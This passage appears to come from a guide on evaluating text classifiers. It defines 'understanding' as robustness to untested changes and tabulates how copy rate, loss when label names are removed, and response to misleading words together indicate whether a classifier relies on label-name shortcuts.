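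The narrower sense of "understanding" is the useful one for anyone choosing a classifier. In this sense, saying that a classifier understands its texts means predicting that it will also handle changes nobody has tested. Stable results under many different changes support that prediction, and evidence about the classifier's internal workings can strengthen it.

### What each pattern of results supports

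In the table, a copy rate counts as high if it is clearly above the gold match rate. The loss on removal is compared with the loss from random deletion in the affected texts, and the effect of wrong words is compared with the effect of a neutral word. Each claim holds only for texts like the ones tested.

| Copy rate | Loss on removal | Wrong words | Strongest claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Large | Follows | The classifier uses the names, needs them in many texts and goes wrong when they mislead. This is the clearest sign of a shortcut. |
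| High | Large | Ignores | It needs the names, but other content can overrule a wrong one, as in copying guided by the content. |
| High | Small | Follows | It uses the names, although the texts usually contain enough other evidence. |
| High | Small | Ignores | It favours labels that appear in the text, but there is no sign that it needs them there. |
| Low | Large | Follows | It uses and needs the names, even though the copy rate looked harmless. |
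| Low | Large | Ignores | It needs the names. If human readers lose as much accuracy, this may be ordinary competent reading. |
| Low | Small | Follows | It can do without the names in ordinary texts, but a misplaced one misleads it. |
| Low | Small | Ignores | There is no sign that it relies on label names. It may still rely on synonyms, brand names or house style. |
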